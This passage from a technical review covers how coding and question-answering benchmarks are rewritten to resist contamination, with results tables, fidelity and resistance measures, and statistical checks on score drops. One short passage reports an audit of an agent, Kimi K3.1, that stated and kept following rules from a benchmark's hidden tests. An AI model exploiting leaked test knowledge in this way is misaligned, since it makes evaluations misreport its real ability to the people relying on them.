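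*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) separates the two effects more cleanly, for tasks that an agent carries out on a command line. Writing the solution first raised the average pass rate at validation from 41.8% to 65.9% when each round started from fresh seeds, and from 55.0% to 74.1% when each round built on the previous round's tasks. Writing the solution first therefore added 19 to 24 percentage points, and building on earlier tasks added 8 to 13.

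The likely reason is that a model can easily describe a task that it can't solve correctly. If it starts from working code, a solution exists, and the remaining risk is that the description doesn't match the code. The idea is older than BenchEvolver. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) changes the code of a seed problem, writes a new problem around it, and checks whether a model that solves the new problem gets the same answer as the code.

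The researchers also used the loop on SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks where brute-force solvers are rarely possible. Here a model tries to solve each variant from the description alone, up to three times. The description counts as complete if the best attempt passes at least half the tests, whereas a panel model has to pass all of them. A description that omits a necessary convention could therefore pass the check, and the problem would then look hard because nobody can guess the convention. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 89% to 98% of the accepted SciCode variants valid, depending on the generator. Requiring at least one independent solution to pass every test would be safer, although it would also remove some sound but very hard problems.

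### What experts thought of the new problems

Six experts in competitive programming reviewed 207 variants of 72 LiveCodeBench seeds. They worked through groups of two to four problems without knowing which was the seed or which model had written the others. For each problem, they listed the algorithms and data structures it required and rated its clarity, novelty and difficulty from 1 to 5.

The average difficulty rose from 1.83 for the seeds to 3.21 for the variants. The experts' median estimate of the problems' ratings on the contest site Codeforces also rose, from 1125 to 2100, roughly from a beginner's problem to one for a strong competitor. Clarity rose from 4.45 to 4.83, which is good evidence that the variants are harder because of the programming they require and not because the descriptions are confusing.

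The experts found 19 categories of algorithm in the seeds and 30 in the variants. Simple search and simulation made up a third of the seeds' labels, while the variants more often needed specialised data structures. In 95.6% of the groups, at least one variant needed a category that its seed did not. These counts favour the variants because there were almost three times as many of them, and a larger set will usually cover more categories. Comparing each seed with one randomly chosen variant would be fairer.

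Many of the changes are also standard ones that competitive programmers know well. One seed problem is to find the largest value that occurs only once in a list. Its first variant repeats the task for many sections of the list, and its second applies it to paths through a tree. *AutoCode* (2025), which describes a system for writing new contest problems, concludes that models are good at recombining known algorithms but struggle to invent new kinds of reasoning. BenchEvolver's variants seem to fit that description, with an average novelty of 3.10. They test a wider knowledge of algorithms than the seeds, which is an improvement, but they may not show how well a model handles an unfamiliar idea.

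### LiveCodeBench-Plus

The researchers used the loop to build a benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus, from problems that the panel already solved reliably. For the medium problems, the panel was GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 3 Flash also generated the variants. For the hard problems, the panel was GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the variants. The loop produced 35 variants of 23 medium seed problems and 55 variants of 43 hard ones.

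People then reviewed the variants for correctness and quality. The researchers also removed every variant whose average solve rate across eight models was below 5% or above 75%. Of the 90 variants, 64 remained, and the researchers added 27 difficult original problems from LiveCodeBench, for a total of 91.

The table shows pass@1 in percent for the eight models. The seed and variant columns cover all 90 variants, before the last filter, and the drops are in percentage points.

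| Model | LiveCodeBench-Plus | Drop, medium | Medium seeds | Medium variants | Drop, hard | Hard seeds | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.6 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 34.8 | 97.1 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.1 | 21.4 | 100.0 | 78.6 | 39.7 (panel) | 96.5 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.1 | 24.6 | 98.9 | 74.3 | 45.1 (panel) | 94.8 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.0 | 22.1 | 95.7 | 73.6 | 37.3 | 87.8 | 50.5 |
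| Qwen 3.7 Max | 47.5 | 30.7 | 97.8 | 67.1 | 15.8 | 74.4 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1 | 20.9 (panel) | 88.0 | 67.1 | 38.8 | 82.0 | 43.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.6 | 36.4 (panel) | 95.7 | 59.3 | 58.0 | 79.7 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.5 | 38.6 | 95.7 | 57.1 | 60.5 | 83.7 | 23.2 |

Average scores fell from 96.5% to 69.6% on the medium problems and from 87.0% to 45.7% on the hard ones. The models' scores also varied more on the variants. Seven of the eight models scored between 95.7% and 100% on the medium seeds, while scores on LiveCodeBench-Plus ranged from 27.5% to 62.6%.

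The order at the top is less certain because GPT-5.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.5 points, or about three problems. Reasoning settings also differed, with medium effort for the GPT models, a high setting for DeepSeek, and automatically adjusted reasoning length for the Gemini models. The 600-second limit on each request may have lowered the scores of models that reason for a long time, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

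### Why these drops are not evidence of a leak

The seeds may well have leaked, since all eight models are newer than LiveCodeBench's problems. But the variants need a different and usually harder algorithm, so even a model that had never seen the seeds would do worse on the variants. If the size of the drop measured contamination, one would expect a model's drop to be similar on the medium and hard problems, but Qwen 3.7 Max has the third-largest drop on the medium problems and by far the smallest on the hard ones.

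The way the researchers chose the problems enlarges the drop further. They chose seeds that the panel solved and variants that it failed, and both results depend partly on luck. Suppose the variants were no harder than the seeds, and the panel models solved any of them 80% of the time. If the loop kept every variant with at most five successes in eight attempts, it would keep about one in five purely by luck. The kept variants would average 58% on those attempts but 80% on new ones. Anyone who publishes scores for panel models should therefore rerun those models on the selected problems.

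Luck of this kind can't explain most of the published drop, because it affects only the panel. The six models outside the panel lost an average of 26 points on the medium problems and 41 on the hard ones, so the variants are harder for models in general.

Selecting problems that models fail also raises the share of faulty ones. Suppose 5 of 100 variants have faults that make every program fail, and the panel finds 30 of the other 95 hard enough. The loop keeps 35 variants, and 14% of them are faulty, up from 5%. The human review and the 5% minimum score in LiveCodeBench-Plus are sensible protections against this, but a fault that makes only some correct programs fail could survive both.

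The final filter also used the scores of the same eight models. It removed problems that were too easy for them, which lowers their average on the remaining problems. The filter on the 27 original problems has the same effect. The LiveCodeBench-Plus scores are useful for comparing models, but GPT-5.5's score of 62.6% does not mean that it fails a third of contest problems in general.

### Whether the panel lost more

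A model may be at a disadvantage if its failures were used to choose which problems to keep. In the table, panel members lost slightly more than the others on average, 28.7 points against 26.2 on the medium problems and 42.4 against 40.9 on the hard ones. These differences are weak evidence of a disadvantage, because each set has only two panel members and the drops on the hard problems range from 16 to 61 points.

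Comparing each model's drops on the medium and hard problems also doesn't settle whether being in the panel makes a model's drop larger. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were in the panel only for the hard problems, dropped 19.4 points more on those than on the medium ones. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which were in the panel only for the medium problems, still dropped 19.8 points more on the hard ones. If being in the panel had a large effect, the difference should have been greater for the first pair. But the second pair are weaker models, which may lose more on hard problems anyway, and this could hide the effect.

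Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each on the panel for variants they had written themselves, and each one's score fell less than that of the GPT model on the same panel. Familiarity with their own problems may have offset the harm that the selection did to their scores, or they may have been better at these problems anyway.

To settle this, researchers could run the loop several times on the same seeds with a different panel each time. Phang, Chen and colleagues did something similar with questions about language in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used each of 18 models to filter out easy questions, then tested all the models on what remained. Filtering with stronger models generally lowered all the models' scores, but scores fell most for models built on the same base as the filtering model, and the ranking changed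 with the choice of filter. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed, as one would expect if selection collects faulty or debatable items.

Problems that one model fails may be easy for a stronger one. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) removed questions from a Ukrainian judges' exam that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the four options alone. Given only the options for the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku got 20.4% right, below the 25% expected by chance, but GPT-5.6 got 51.5% right. Guessing from answer options differs from writing programs, but the result is a good reason to test a new benchmark on models stronger than those on the panel.

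*CODA-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis tasks for coding agents, randomly picks three of four models in each round to try to solve the task and has the fourth propose how to make it harder. This keeps the tasks from depending on the weaknesses of a single model. But all four models still help select the tasks, so a fair ranking would leave them out or mark their scores.

### Training on the harder problems

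BenchEvolver also used evolved problems as training data for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that both generated the variants and served as the panel. The researchers began with 880 LiveCodeBench problems from before 2025 and rewrote only those that the model solved in all five attempts. The loop kept a variant if the model solved it sometimes, but less often than the seed. This produced 586 variants of 404 seeds.

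The training method was reinforcement learning, with 16 programs for each problem and a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 for failing. (Answers without a code block lose 0.1.) The update depends on how each reward compares with the average of the 16:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If 4 of the 16 programs pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing programs get an advantage of +0.75 and the failing ones get −0.25. Training then makes programs like the passing ones more likely and programs like the failing ones less likely. If all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. So saturated problems make poor training data, but a harder variant can make a seed useful again.

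The table shows pass@1 in percent on three sets of problems not used in training. The evolved medium problems are the 35 variants described above.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench, hard (80 problems) | LiveCodeBench Pro, easy (96) | Evolved medium problems (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 64.6 | 30.5 |
| Seeds | 45.1 | 70.8 | 33.7 |
| Variants | 47.6 | 71.8 | 38.2 |
| Seeds and variants | 48.7 | 72.9 | 37.3 |

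Adding the variants to the seeds raised scores by a further 3.6 points on the hard LiveCodeBench problems, about three problems out of 80, and by two problems out of 96 on LiveCodeBench Pro. The researchers ran each training mix only twice and reported the best checkpoint from each run, chosen by its score on the test problems. This makes all the trained scores somewhat too high. The combined set is also larger, but its size alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because training on the 586 variants alone gave slightly better results than training on the 880 seeds. The results favour the variants on all three tests, but the size of their benefit on ordinary contest problems is uncertain.

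Training on variants alone helped most on the evolved medium problems, where it beat training on seeds by 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 and 1.0 on the other two sets. A different generator wrote those problems, but with the same loop and presumably the same prompts. Part of the gain may therefore come from getting used to the kind of problem the loop produces, as WizardCoder probably did with EvoEval's Difficult variants. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a clear case of this in a small model trained on programs it had proposed itself. Most of the model's early gains on the loop's own test questions came from adapting to how they were phrased, so the researcher needed a separate exam to measure real progress.

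BenchEvolver presents it as an advantage that the same problems can reveal a model's weaknesses and then help correct them. But a problem used for training no longer works as a test, so a developer who wants both uses should divide the seeds into two groups before rewriting them. Dividing the variants afterward is not enough, because two variants of the same seed can share most of their solution.

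Test problems that are separate from the training problems may still not be entirely new to a model if both sets come from similar rewrites. Ordinary training data already includes such rewrites. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes contest problems that a generator made by combining the ideas of two existing problems, much as in EvoEval's Combine set. Testing a model on recent contest problems written by people would help distinguish better programming ability from practice with such rewrites.

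### A procedure that rewrites its own instructions

In BenchEvolver, people write the prompts and the rules of the loop, and these stay fixed. *MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a model revise them. In the inner loop, Claude Sonnet 5 follows written instructions to turn seed problems into new tasks with programs that score the answers. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 then attempt the tasks. In the outer loop, Claude reads the results, proposes changes to the instructions, rates the proposals and applies the best. The aim is a benchmark with a low average score and a large gap between the two models' scores.

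In ten rounds on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Claude applied 20 of its 23 proposed changes to the instructions (87%). In five rounds on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it applied 10 of 12 (83%). These rates don't measure the quality of the problems.

The researchers asked Claude Opus 5 whether each task was a sound new version of its seed, whether it tested the intended ability, and whether its scoring program was reliable. It judged that 70% of the final-round tasks in each subject met all three conditions, compared with 44% of programming tasks and 49% of mathematics tasks over all rounds. People who checked a sample agreed with the overall verdict 80% of the time, but only 68% on whether a task tested the intended ability. If the verdicts are right, nearly a third of the final tasks have a serious fault, and some of the failures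 on them don't measure the tested model's ability.

When low scores are the goal, formatting failures can be mistaken for difficulty, as happened in the first programming round. Claude scored 30.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 25.8%, which made the benchmark look very hard. But in 121 of 180 cases the answer failed because of its format, for example because the model had put explanatory text around it. After the system changed the instructions to require clear answer markers, the scores rose to 94.8% and 59.1%, so the tasks had been easy. A builder should read a sample of failed answers before believing any sudden drop.

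By round 10, Claude scored 83.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 29.3%. Chen, Chen and colleagues compare this 54.6-point gap with the 4.2-point gap in the first round, but that round's scores mostly reflected formatting failures. On the original CodeContests problems, the gap was already 24.9 points, with Claude at 83.5%. The tasks had therefore become much harder for GPT-5.4, which ran without extended reasoning, but no harder for Claude, which wrote them.

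The researchers tested the final programming tasks on three models that took no part in the loop. With extended reasoning turned on, scores fell by 2 points for DeepSeek V3.1, 8 for Kimi K2.5 and 21 for Gemini 2.5 Flash compared with the original problems. Without it, DeepSeek lost 34 points and Gemini 18, while Kimi gained 4. The new tasks are thus much harder for some models than for others, so their average difficulty depends heavily on which models one tests.

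The type of task changed as well. One seed asks for a list of numbers that satisfies an equation. By round 9, the task was to find an input that fools a faulty checking program. Stricter rules for the answer's format were part of the added difficulty in 91% of the programming tasks. Reading code closely and following a format are useful skills, but a model that fails such a task may still be able to write the program the seed asked for.

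The mathematics experiment, however, gives a good reason to measure difficulty instead of trusting the prompt to produce harder problems. When Claude wrote new tasks without feedback from test runs, DeepSeek's score rose from 90% on the original problems to 100%. The score was 81.7% with feedback but fixed instructions, and 32.2% with the full system. Some of that last drop may come from faulty tasks, but the rise to 100% shows that a model trying to write harder problems can easily write easier ones, which only running other models on them will reveal.

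## Whether rewriting protects a benchmark whose problems have leaked

If a seed problem has leaked, a model may also have an advantage on the rewritten variant, because what it learned from the original may still apply when the task has new wording or a new story. Researchers can test this directly by deliberately training a model on the seed problems, rewriting them, and measuring how much of the advantage remains.

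### Training on reworded test problems

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained two CodeLlama models on reworded versions of HumanEval and tested them on the original. To make these versions, they changed the coding style, names and implementation, or translated the programs into other programming languages.

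| Training data | CodeLlama 7B, pass@1 | CodeLlama 13B, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| No HumanEval training | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| HumanEval translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| HumanEval translated into five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| HumanEval reworded in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| HumanEval itself | 100% | 100% |

Training on rewordings of the test was enough to lift two small models past GPT-4, the best model at the time, which scored 67.0%. The larger of the two gained 70% as much from training on the Python rewordings as from training on the test itself. Part of any such gain may come from general practice at short exercises, and scores on a second benchmark could show whether it does.

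Developers usually look for leaked problems by searching their training data for text that matches the benchmark. A search for shared ten-word sequences found none of the Python rewordings, partly because the rewording procedure repeated each attempt until an overlap check found nothing. Yang and colleagues also searched real training data for items similar to HumanEval's 164 problems and had GPT-4 judge whether each pair was the same problem. They found rewordings of 31 problems in a small sample of The Stack, a collection of public code, and of 13 in a set of 78,300 exercises made with Evol-Instruct. A developer can therefore train on reworded test problems without intending to.

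If training on reworded problems helps a model with the originals, the reverse should also hold. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned models on general instructions mixed with leaked questions, each repeated three times, and compared them with models fine-tuned on the general instructions alone. Paraphrasing the questions removed none of the advantage from the leak. On leaked questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the leak raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 28.7% to 97.6%, and on paraphrases that were not in the training data, from 24.9% to 97.1%.

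Rewriting a leaked problem gives little protection if only the wording changes. The planted leak of MBPP+ problems described earlier raised scores on the reworded problems almost as much as on the originals, even though a program is longer to remember than the right option in a multiple-choice test. Giving the problem a new story may protect it more, since a planted leak did not raise scores on Chen and colleagues' DyCodeEval variants, at least in two small Llama models.

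### What current training data contain

A variant that keeps its seed's solution may also match a task that entered the training data from another source. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such tasks in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the rest, and counted a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem.

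They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of a set of Codeforces problems. The best published filter they tried removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

This definition of a duplicate is broad. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is an ordinary function that does this. Such code would be on the internet even if MBPP had never existed, so the 100% figure reflects how common MBPP's exercises are as much as it reflects leaks. The duplicate's origin makes little difference to someone building variants, though, because code that duplicates the seed problem in this sense also duplicates any variant with the same solution, even if the variant has a new story.

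Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half of MBPP and tested it on both halves. Training on exact copies raised its score by 16.6 percentage points on the half it had seen and 2.4 on the other. Training on semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points. The standard error of each score is about 3.4 points, so the 7.2-point gain on unseen problems could be due to chance. Semantic duplicates also raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, which suggests that the model got better at short Python exercises in general.

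On other benchmarks, the gain on unseen problems was much clearer. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, the gain was about 20 points, while the score on a comparison benchmark stayed flat. Olmo 3 was close to guessing on that second benchmark, so the comparison is weak. When Chai and colleagues leaked TruthfulQA questions to Mistral, its score on other TruthfulQA questions rose from 26.9% to 86.1%, but a leak of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, added only 7 points on other MMLU questions. A model can learn a benchmark's style as well as its answers, and rewriting the problems in the same style doesn't remove that advantage.

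Training data also still contains plain copies of benchmark problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and one test problem, and let them keep writing after they answered. Some then wrote out other problems from the same test. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval's problems together with their reference solutions, in one case including a spelling mistake. MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9% and Hy3-preview-Base 7%.

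These rates are minimums because only complete matches count. ERNIE's rate was 6% on HumanEval+, even though HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval. The rates probably differ because HumanEval+ has its own reference solutions. A builder who checked only HumanEval+ would have wrongly concluded that the model had seen almost none of the problems.

The paper also recalculates each score, counting every reproduced problem as failed. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.7%. The adjusted score is a lower limit, since the model could presumably solve many of these problems without having seen them.

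### Fidelity and resistance

A good rewrite for detecting contamination has to do two things: keep the test the same for a model that has never seen it, and remove the advantage of one that has. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, measure these separately. Each measure is the share of problems on which two sets of pass-or-fail results agree:

fidelity = agreement between a clean model's results on the seeds and its results on the variants

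resistance = agreement between the model's results on the variants before and after it trains on the seeds

Fidelity and resistance both range from 0 to 1. Leaving the benchmark unchanged gives a fidelity of 1 but usually poor resistance. Replacing a mathematics test with a history test would give high resistance but poor fidelity.

Earlier studies compared average scores. Some treated a drop in a contaminated model's score as a sign that rewriting had worked, although the variants might simply have been harder. Others checked whether the contaminated model's score on the variants matched a clean model's score on the seeds. Matching averages can hide large differences on individual problems, as this example with five problems shows.

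| Results | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, seeds | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 60% |
| Clean model, variants | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | 60% |
| Contaminated model, variants | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | 80% |

The clean model scores 60% on both sets because the rewrite made two problems harder and two easier, and these changes cancelled out. They might not cancel out for another model. Only problem 1 has the same result in both of the clean model's rows, so fidelity is 1/5, or 0.2. Between the last two rows, only problem 2 changes, so resistance is 4/5, or 0.8.

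Low fidelity is a fault only if the variants are meant to replace the seeds. EvoEval's Difficult set and BenchEvolver's problems are meant to be harder than their seeds, so a fidelity near 1 would mean they had failed to be harder.

### Twenty rewrites and two kinds of leak

Sun and colleagues started with 14 models and used three detection methods to exclude any that seemed to have seen the benchmarks already. Ten models remained, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They contaminated each model in two ways. For the mild leak, they mixed three copies of the benchmark into 20,000 general examples and trained for one round. For the intensive leak, they trained for three rounds on the benchmark alone.

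GPT-4o rewrote the questions in 20 ways. Sixteen were meant to preserve the meaning, such as adding typing errors, substituting synonyms, translating the text, or combining several changes. In the other four, GPT-4o wrote new questions based on the old ones. The table shows some of the results on MMLU, averaged over the ten models.

| Rewrite | Fidelity | Resistance, mild leak | Resistance, intensive leak |
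|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Irrelevant text added | 0.948 | 0.885 | 0.860 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
| MPA (six changes combined) | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question in a similar style | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| New question that requires analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Light rewrites kept the test much the same but barely improved its resistance to leaks. The intensive leak changed 14.8% of the results on the unchanged benchmark and 14.1% when words were replaced with synonyms. With new analysis questions, the leak changed 3.6% of the results, but a clean model's results differed from its original results on a third of the questions. None of the 16 meaning-preserving rewrites improved resistance significantly on all five benchmarks, and no rewrite did well overall at both resisting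 leaks and preserving a clean model's results.

Some of the lost fidelity comes from faulty rewrites. When MPA rewrote a TruthfulQA question about the age at which you can vote, it added a scenario set in the United States, which made the original answer wrong. A person would have to check such rewrites before anyone used them.

The resistance scores need careful reading because they depend on how much the leak changed the models' scores. On a set of school science questions, the mild leak raised some models' scores by less than a point, so a rewrite had little advantage to remove. Resistance also counts a loss the same as a gain, so it would fall if the extra training damaged a model, even though the model had no advantage on the variants. Here too, a tester should count gains and losses separately.

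Both measures can also be high for a useless test. On RepliQA, a set of questions about invented facts, translation into Chinese gave a fidelity of 0.96 and a resistance of 0.96 or more. Clean models could answer almost none of these questions. One gained 92.9 points from the intensive leak, so it had at most 7.1% right beforehand. If a model fails nearly every question in every version, its results match on nearly all of them. Saturated coding benchmarks cause the reverse problem, since a model that passes 99% of the problems in every version has a fidelity and a resistance of at least 0.98 however the problems are rewritten.

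### What may differ for code

None of Sun and colleagues' five benchmarks involves programming, and three are multiple-choice. The planted leak in MBPP+ allows a rough comparison, because the difference between two averages limits how many individual results can match. If a model passes 61.5% of the seeds and 44.2% of the variants, at least 17.3% of the results must differ, so fidelity is at most 0.83.

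| Rewrite of the leaked MBPP+ problems | Fidelity, at most | Resistance, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| One rule changed | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The actual values may be much lower, but the limits show the same conflict as in question answering. Rewording cannot have had good resistance here, and changing a rule cannot have had very good fidelity. The second limit is less certain because the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, may already have seen MBPP. If so, memorised solutions inflated its score on the seeds, and the true fidelity could be higher.

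There is still reason to expect a better balance for code, because when a rewrite changes a rule in a program, running the new reference solution gives the expected outputs. For other questions, a language model has to supply the new answer and may get it wrong. A builder of a coding benchmark can therefore make a small change that defeats the memorised solution without making the problem much harder, as in most of the MBPP+ variants with one changed rule.

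A leak can even hurt a model's performance on variants of this kind. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit of Kimi K3.1, an agent that stated rules from a benchmark's hidden tests without having been given them. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the agent kept following the original rule. Its failures would lower resistance, even though the leak didn't help it.

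Fidelity should also be compared with a baseline from repeated runs on the seeds. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each problem, two runs agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so fidelity would be about 0.68 even without a rewrite. Rewording can also change results in both directions, as Akli and colleagues saw with code. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports the same for paraphrased questions and notes that memorisation alone cannot explain this pattern.

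For most frontier models, nobody outside the developer can get a copy from before a suspected leak, so outside testers cannot directly measure how well rewriting protects a benchmark from that leak. Instead, they have to deliberately train an open model on the benchmark's problems and test that model.

### How variants age

A published variant can leak just as its seed did. EvoEval's problems and solutions have been public since 2024. Suppose a model trained only on the seeds scores 95% on them and 60% on the variants. A later model trained on both might score 95% and 93%. Its drop is 2 points instead of 35, so anyone who takes a small drop as a sign of a clean model would wrongly conclude that the later model is less contaminated.

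Builders can respond in three ways, each with a different cost.

| Kind of set | Protection against leaks | Comparing scores | Checking by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and public | Ends once models train on it | Easy, until some models have seen it | Anyone can look for faults |
| Private | Lasts while the problems stay secret | Easy, if the set stays the same | Others must trust the owner |
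| Newly generated for each run | Exact problems rarely repeat | Harder, because sets may differ in difficulty | Possible if the owner publishes each set afterwards |

Keeping a set of problems private stops developers from downloading it, but the problems can still leak. For example, testing a model through a company's own service sends the problems to that company. Secrecy also makes it harder to find faults like those in EvoEval, where some examples contradict the problem descriptions.

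*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) found in a simulation of 13 benchmarks that private test sets reduced gaming unevenly and, on three benchmarks, widened the gap they were meant to close. This happened because the private sets weighted skills differently from the public ones. The simulation does not show that any real benchmark has this flaw, but a builder can avoid it by drawing both sets from the same kinds of problem.

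A private test set can also be made public after one use. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) do this with ArxivRoll, a reading comprehension test built from new scientific papers. Every six months they generate a new set, test models on it, publish it and mark it as expired. Outsiders can then check the results, and later training on the expired questions does not compromise the next set. In 2023, Yang and colleagues had already called for one-time exams like this.

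Another compromise is to publish the generator and keep only its random seed secret. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) does this, creating hidden cases by redrawing the numbers in public ones. It accepts a new case only if the reference program can solve it and no small change to that solution scores higher. The operator publishes only overall results, because a model's answer to a hidden case would reveal the case. The same approach suits code rewrites made by a script, such as SchrodingerRepo's new names. A language model may write something different from the same prompt, and its developer may withdraw it, so a benchmark builder who uses one has to save the variants rather than rely on regenerating them.

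Generating a new set of problems for each run gives the most protection. Exact repeats are rare, as the calculation for DyCodeEval showed, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of problems from the same generator. The model then gets practice with the style of the problems, as with BenchEvolver's training problems, and keeping the random seed secret does not prevent this.

Generating new problems also makes scores harder to compare, since one model may get an easier set than another. ArxivRoll generated 32 sets from the same papers, and the standard deviation of Llama 3 8B's score across them was below 1 percentage point. If scores vary that little, testing two models on different sets would add at most about 1.4 points of uncertainty to the difference between their scores. But the next edition uses different papers, so its difficulty could change by more.

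Results can vary far more if the grading changes too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one configuration of LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of tool use, 23 times, with a language model writing new grading criteria for each run. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Independent chance variation on each task could produce a standard deviation of up to 4.7 points, so the new criteria may not be the main cause. Even so, comparing models on one run each would be of little use unless the gap between them were very large.

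The simplest way to keep scores comparable is to test all the models on the same new set and publish it afterwards. To compare one edition with the next, a builder can test a few older models on both. If they score five points lower on the new set, that set is probably harder, and a five-point drop in another model's score is not evidence that it has become worse. At least one of the older models should have downloadable weights, so that the comparison is still possible when companies withdraw the others from their services.

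## Deciding what a drop in score shows

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 seed problems and 68 of the 100 variants made from them, and someone concludes that the seeds were in its training data. (This model and its results are invented, and this section returns to them several times.) A drop of 12 percentage points has many possible causes besides a leak. These steps help to judge the claim:

1. State the claim exactly. A model can repeat familiar solutions without any of the seeds having leaked, so "it relies on old solutions" needs less evidence than "the seeds leaked".
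2. Compare like with like. Both scores should come from the same 100 seeds, with equally strict tests, the same prompt format and the same limit on answer length.
3. Run the seeds and the variants more than once, and count the problems lost and gained.
4. Look for faulty variants without knowing which ones the model failed. Someone who inspects only the failures will remove only failures, which makes the drop look too small.
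5. Check whether the wrong programs behave like the old solutions.
6. Apply the same rewrite to problems newer than the model, and subtract the drop on those.
7. Calculate how uncertain the result is.

The limit on answer length in step 2 is easy to overlook. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested five small open models on school mathematics problems and two rewrites of each. Their first limit, 320 tokens, cut off 30% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. When they raised it to 768 tokens, the model's score on the original problems rose from 71% to 93%. The limit affected originals and rewrites about equally here, but a rewrite that leads to longer answers could lower a score simply because more answers are cut off.

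### Rival explanations

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The variants are harder | Rewrite newer problems in the same way | The score on those drops about as much |
| Some variants are faulty | Have several strong models solve each variant, and work out its examples by hand | The models agree on an output that fails the tests |
| The model is sensitive to wording | Reword each seed several times without changing the task | Scores differ between rewordings as much as between seeds and variants |
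| The generator has an advantage | Make a second set with another developer's model | The size of the drop, or the ranking, depends on the generator |
| Someone kept the variants that models failed | Rerun the models on the rejected variants too | The drop shrinks |
| Results vary from run to run | Run the unchanged seeds again | Nearly as many results change as between seeds and variants |

The same rewrite can make the problems somewhat harder, introduce a few faults and use a style that the tested model handles badly. Rewriting newer problems is the most useful check because all three effects should appear there too. This check does not remove run-to-run variation, and it removes the effect of selection only if the testers selected both sets of variants in the same way.

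### Problems lost and gained

The totals of 80 and 68 do not show which results changed. In the example, the model fails the variants of 17 seeds that it had solved and solves the variants of 5 that it had failed. With n problems, L losses and G gains, the standard error of the drop is:

standard error = √(L + G − (L − G)²/n) / n

Here the standard error is √(22 − 1.44)/100, or 4.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for the drop extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 3 to 21 points. Treating the seeds and variants as unrelated problems would give a wider interval, from 0 to 24 points. Pairing each variant with its seed narrows the interval because most variants have the same result as their seeds.

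The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when few results change. An exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 if every changed result were equally likely to be a loss or a gain. That probability is 1.7%, so the drop is probably real. Smaller splits are much less convincing. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 28 of the solvable problems and Opus 4.8 solved 24. Opus 5 was ahead on six problems and behind on two, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

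Some models' results vary much more between runs than others'. *EarthRecord* (2026) ran 12 models three times each on 226 questions about land change in satellite images. From its counts, we can calculate how many right answers turn wrong when a model is asked the same questions again, without any rewriting. Claude Opus 5.5 got about 201 questions right per run, and about 4 of those were wrong in another run. GPT-6 Luna got about 91 right per run, and about 33 of those were wrong in another run.

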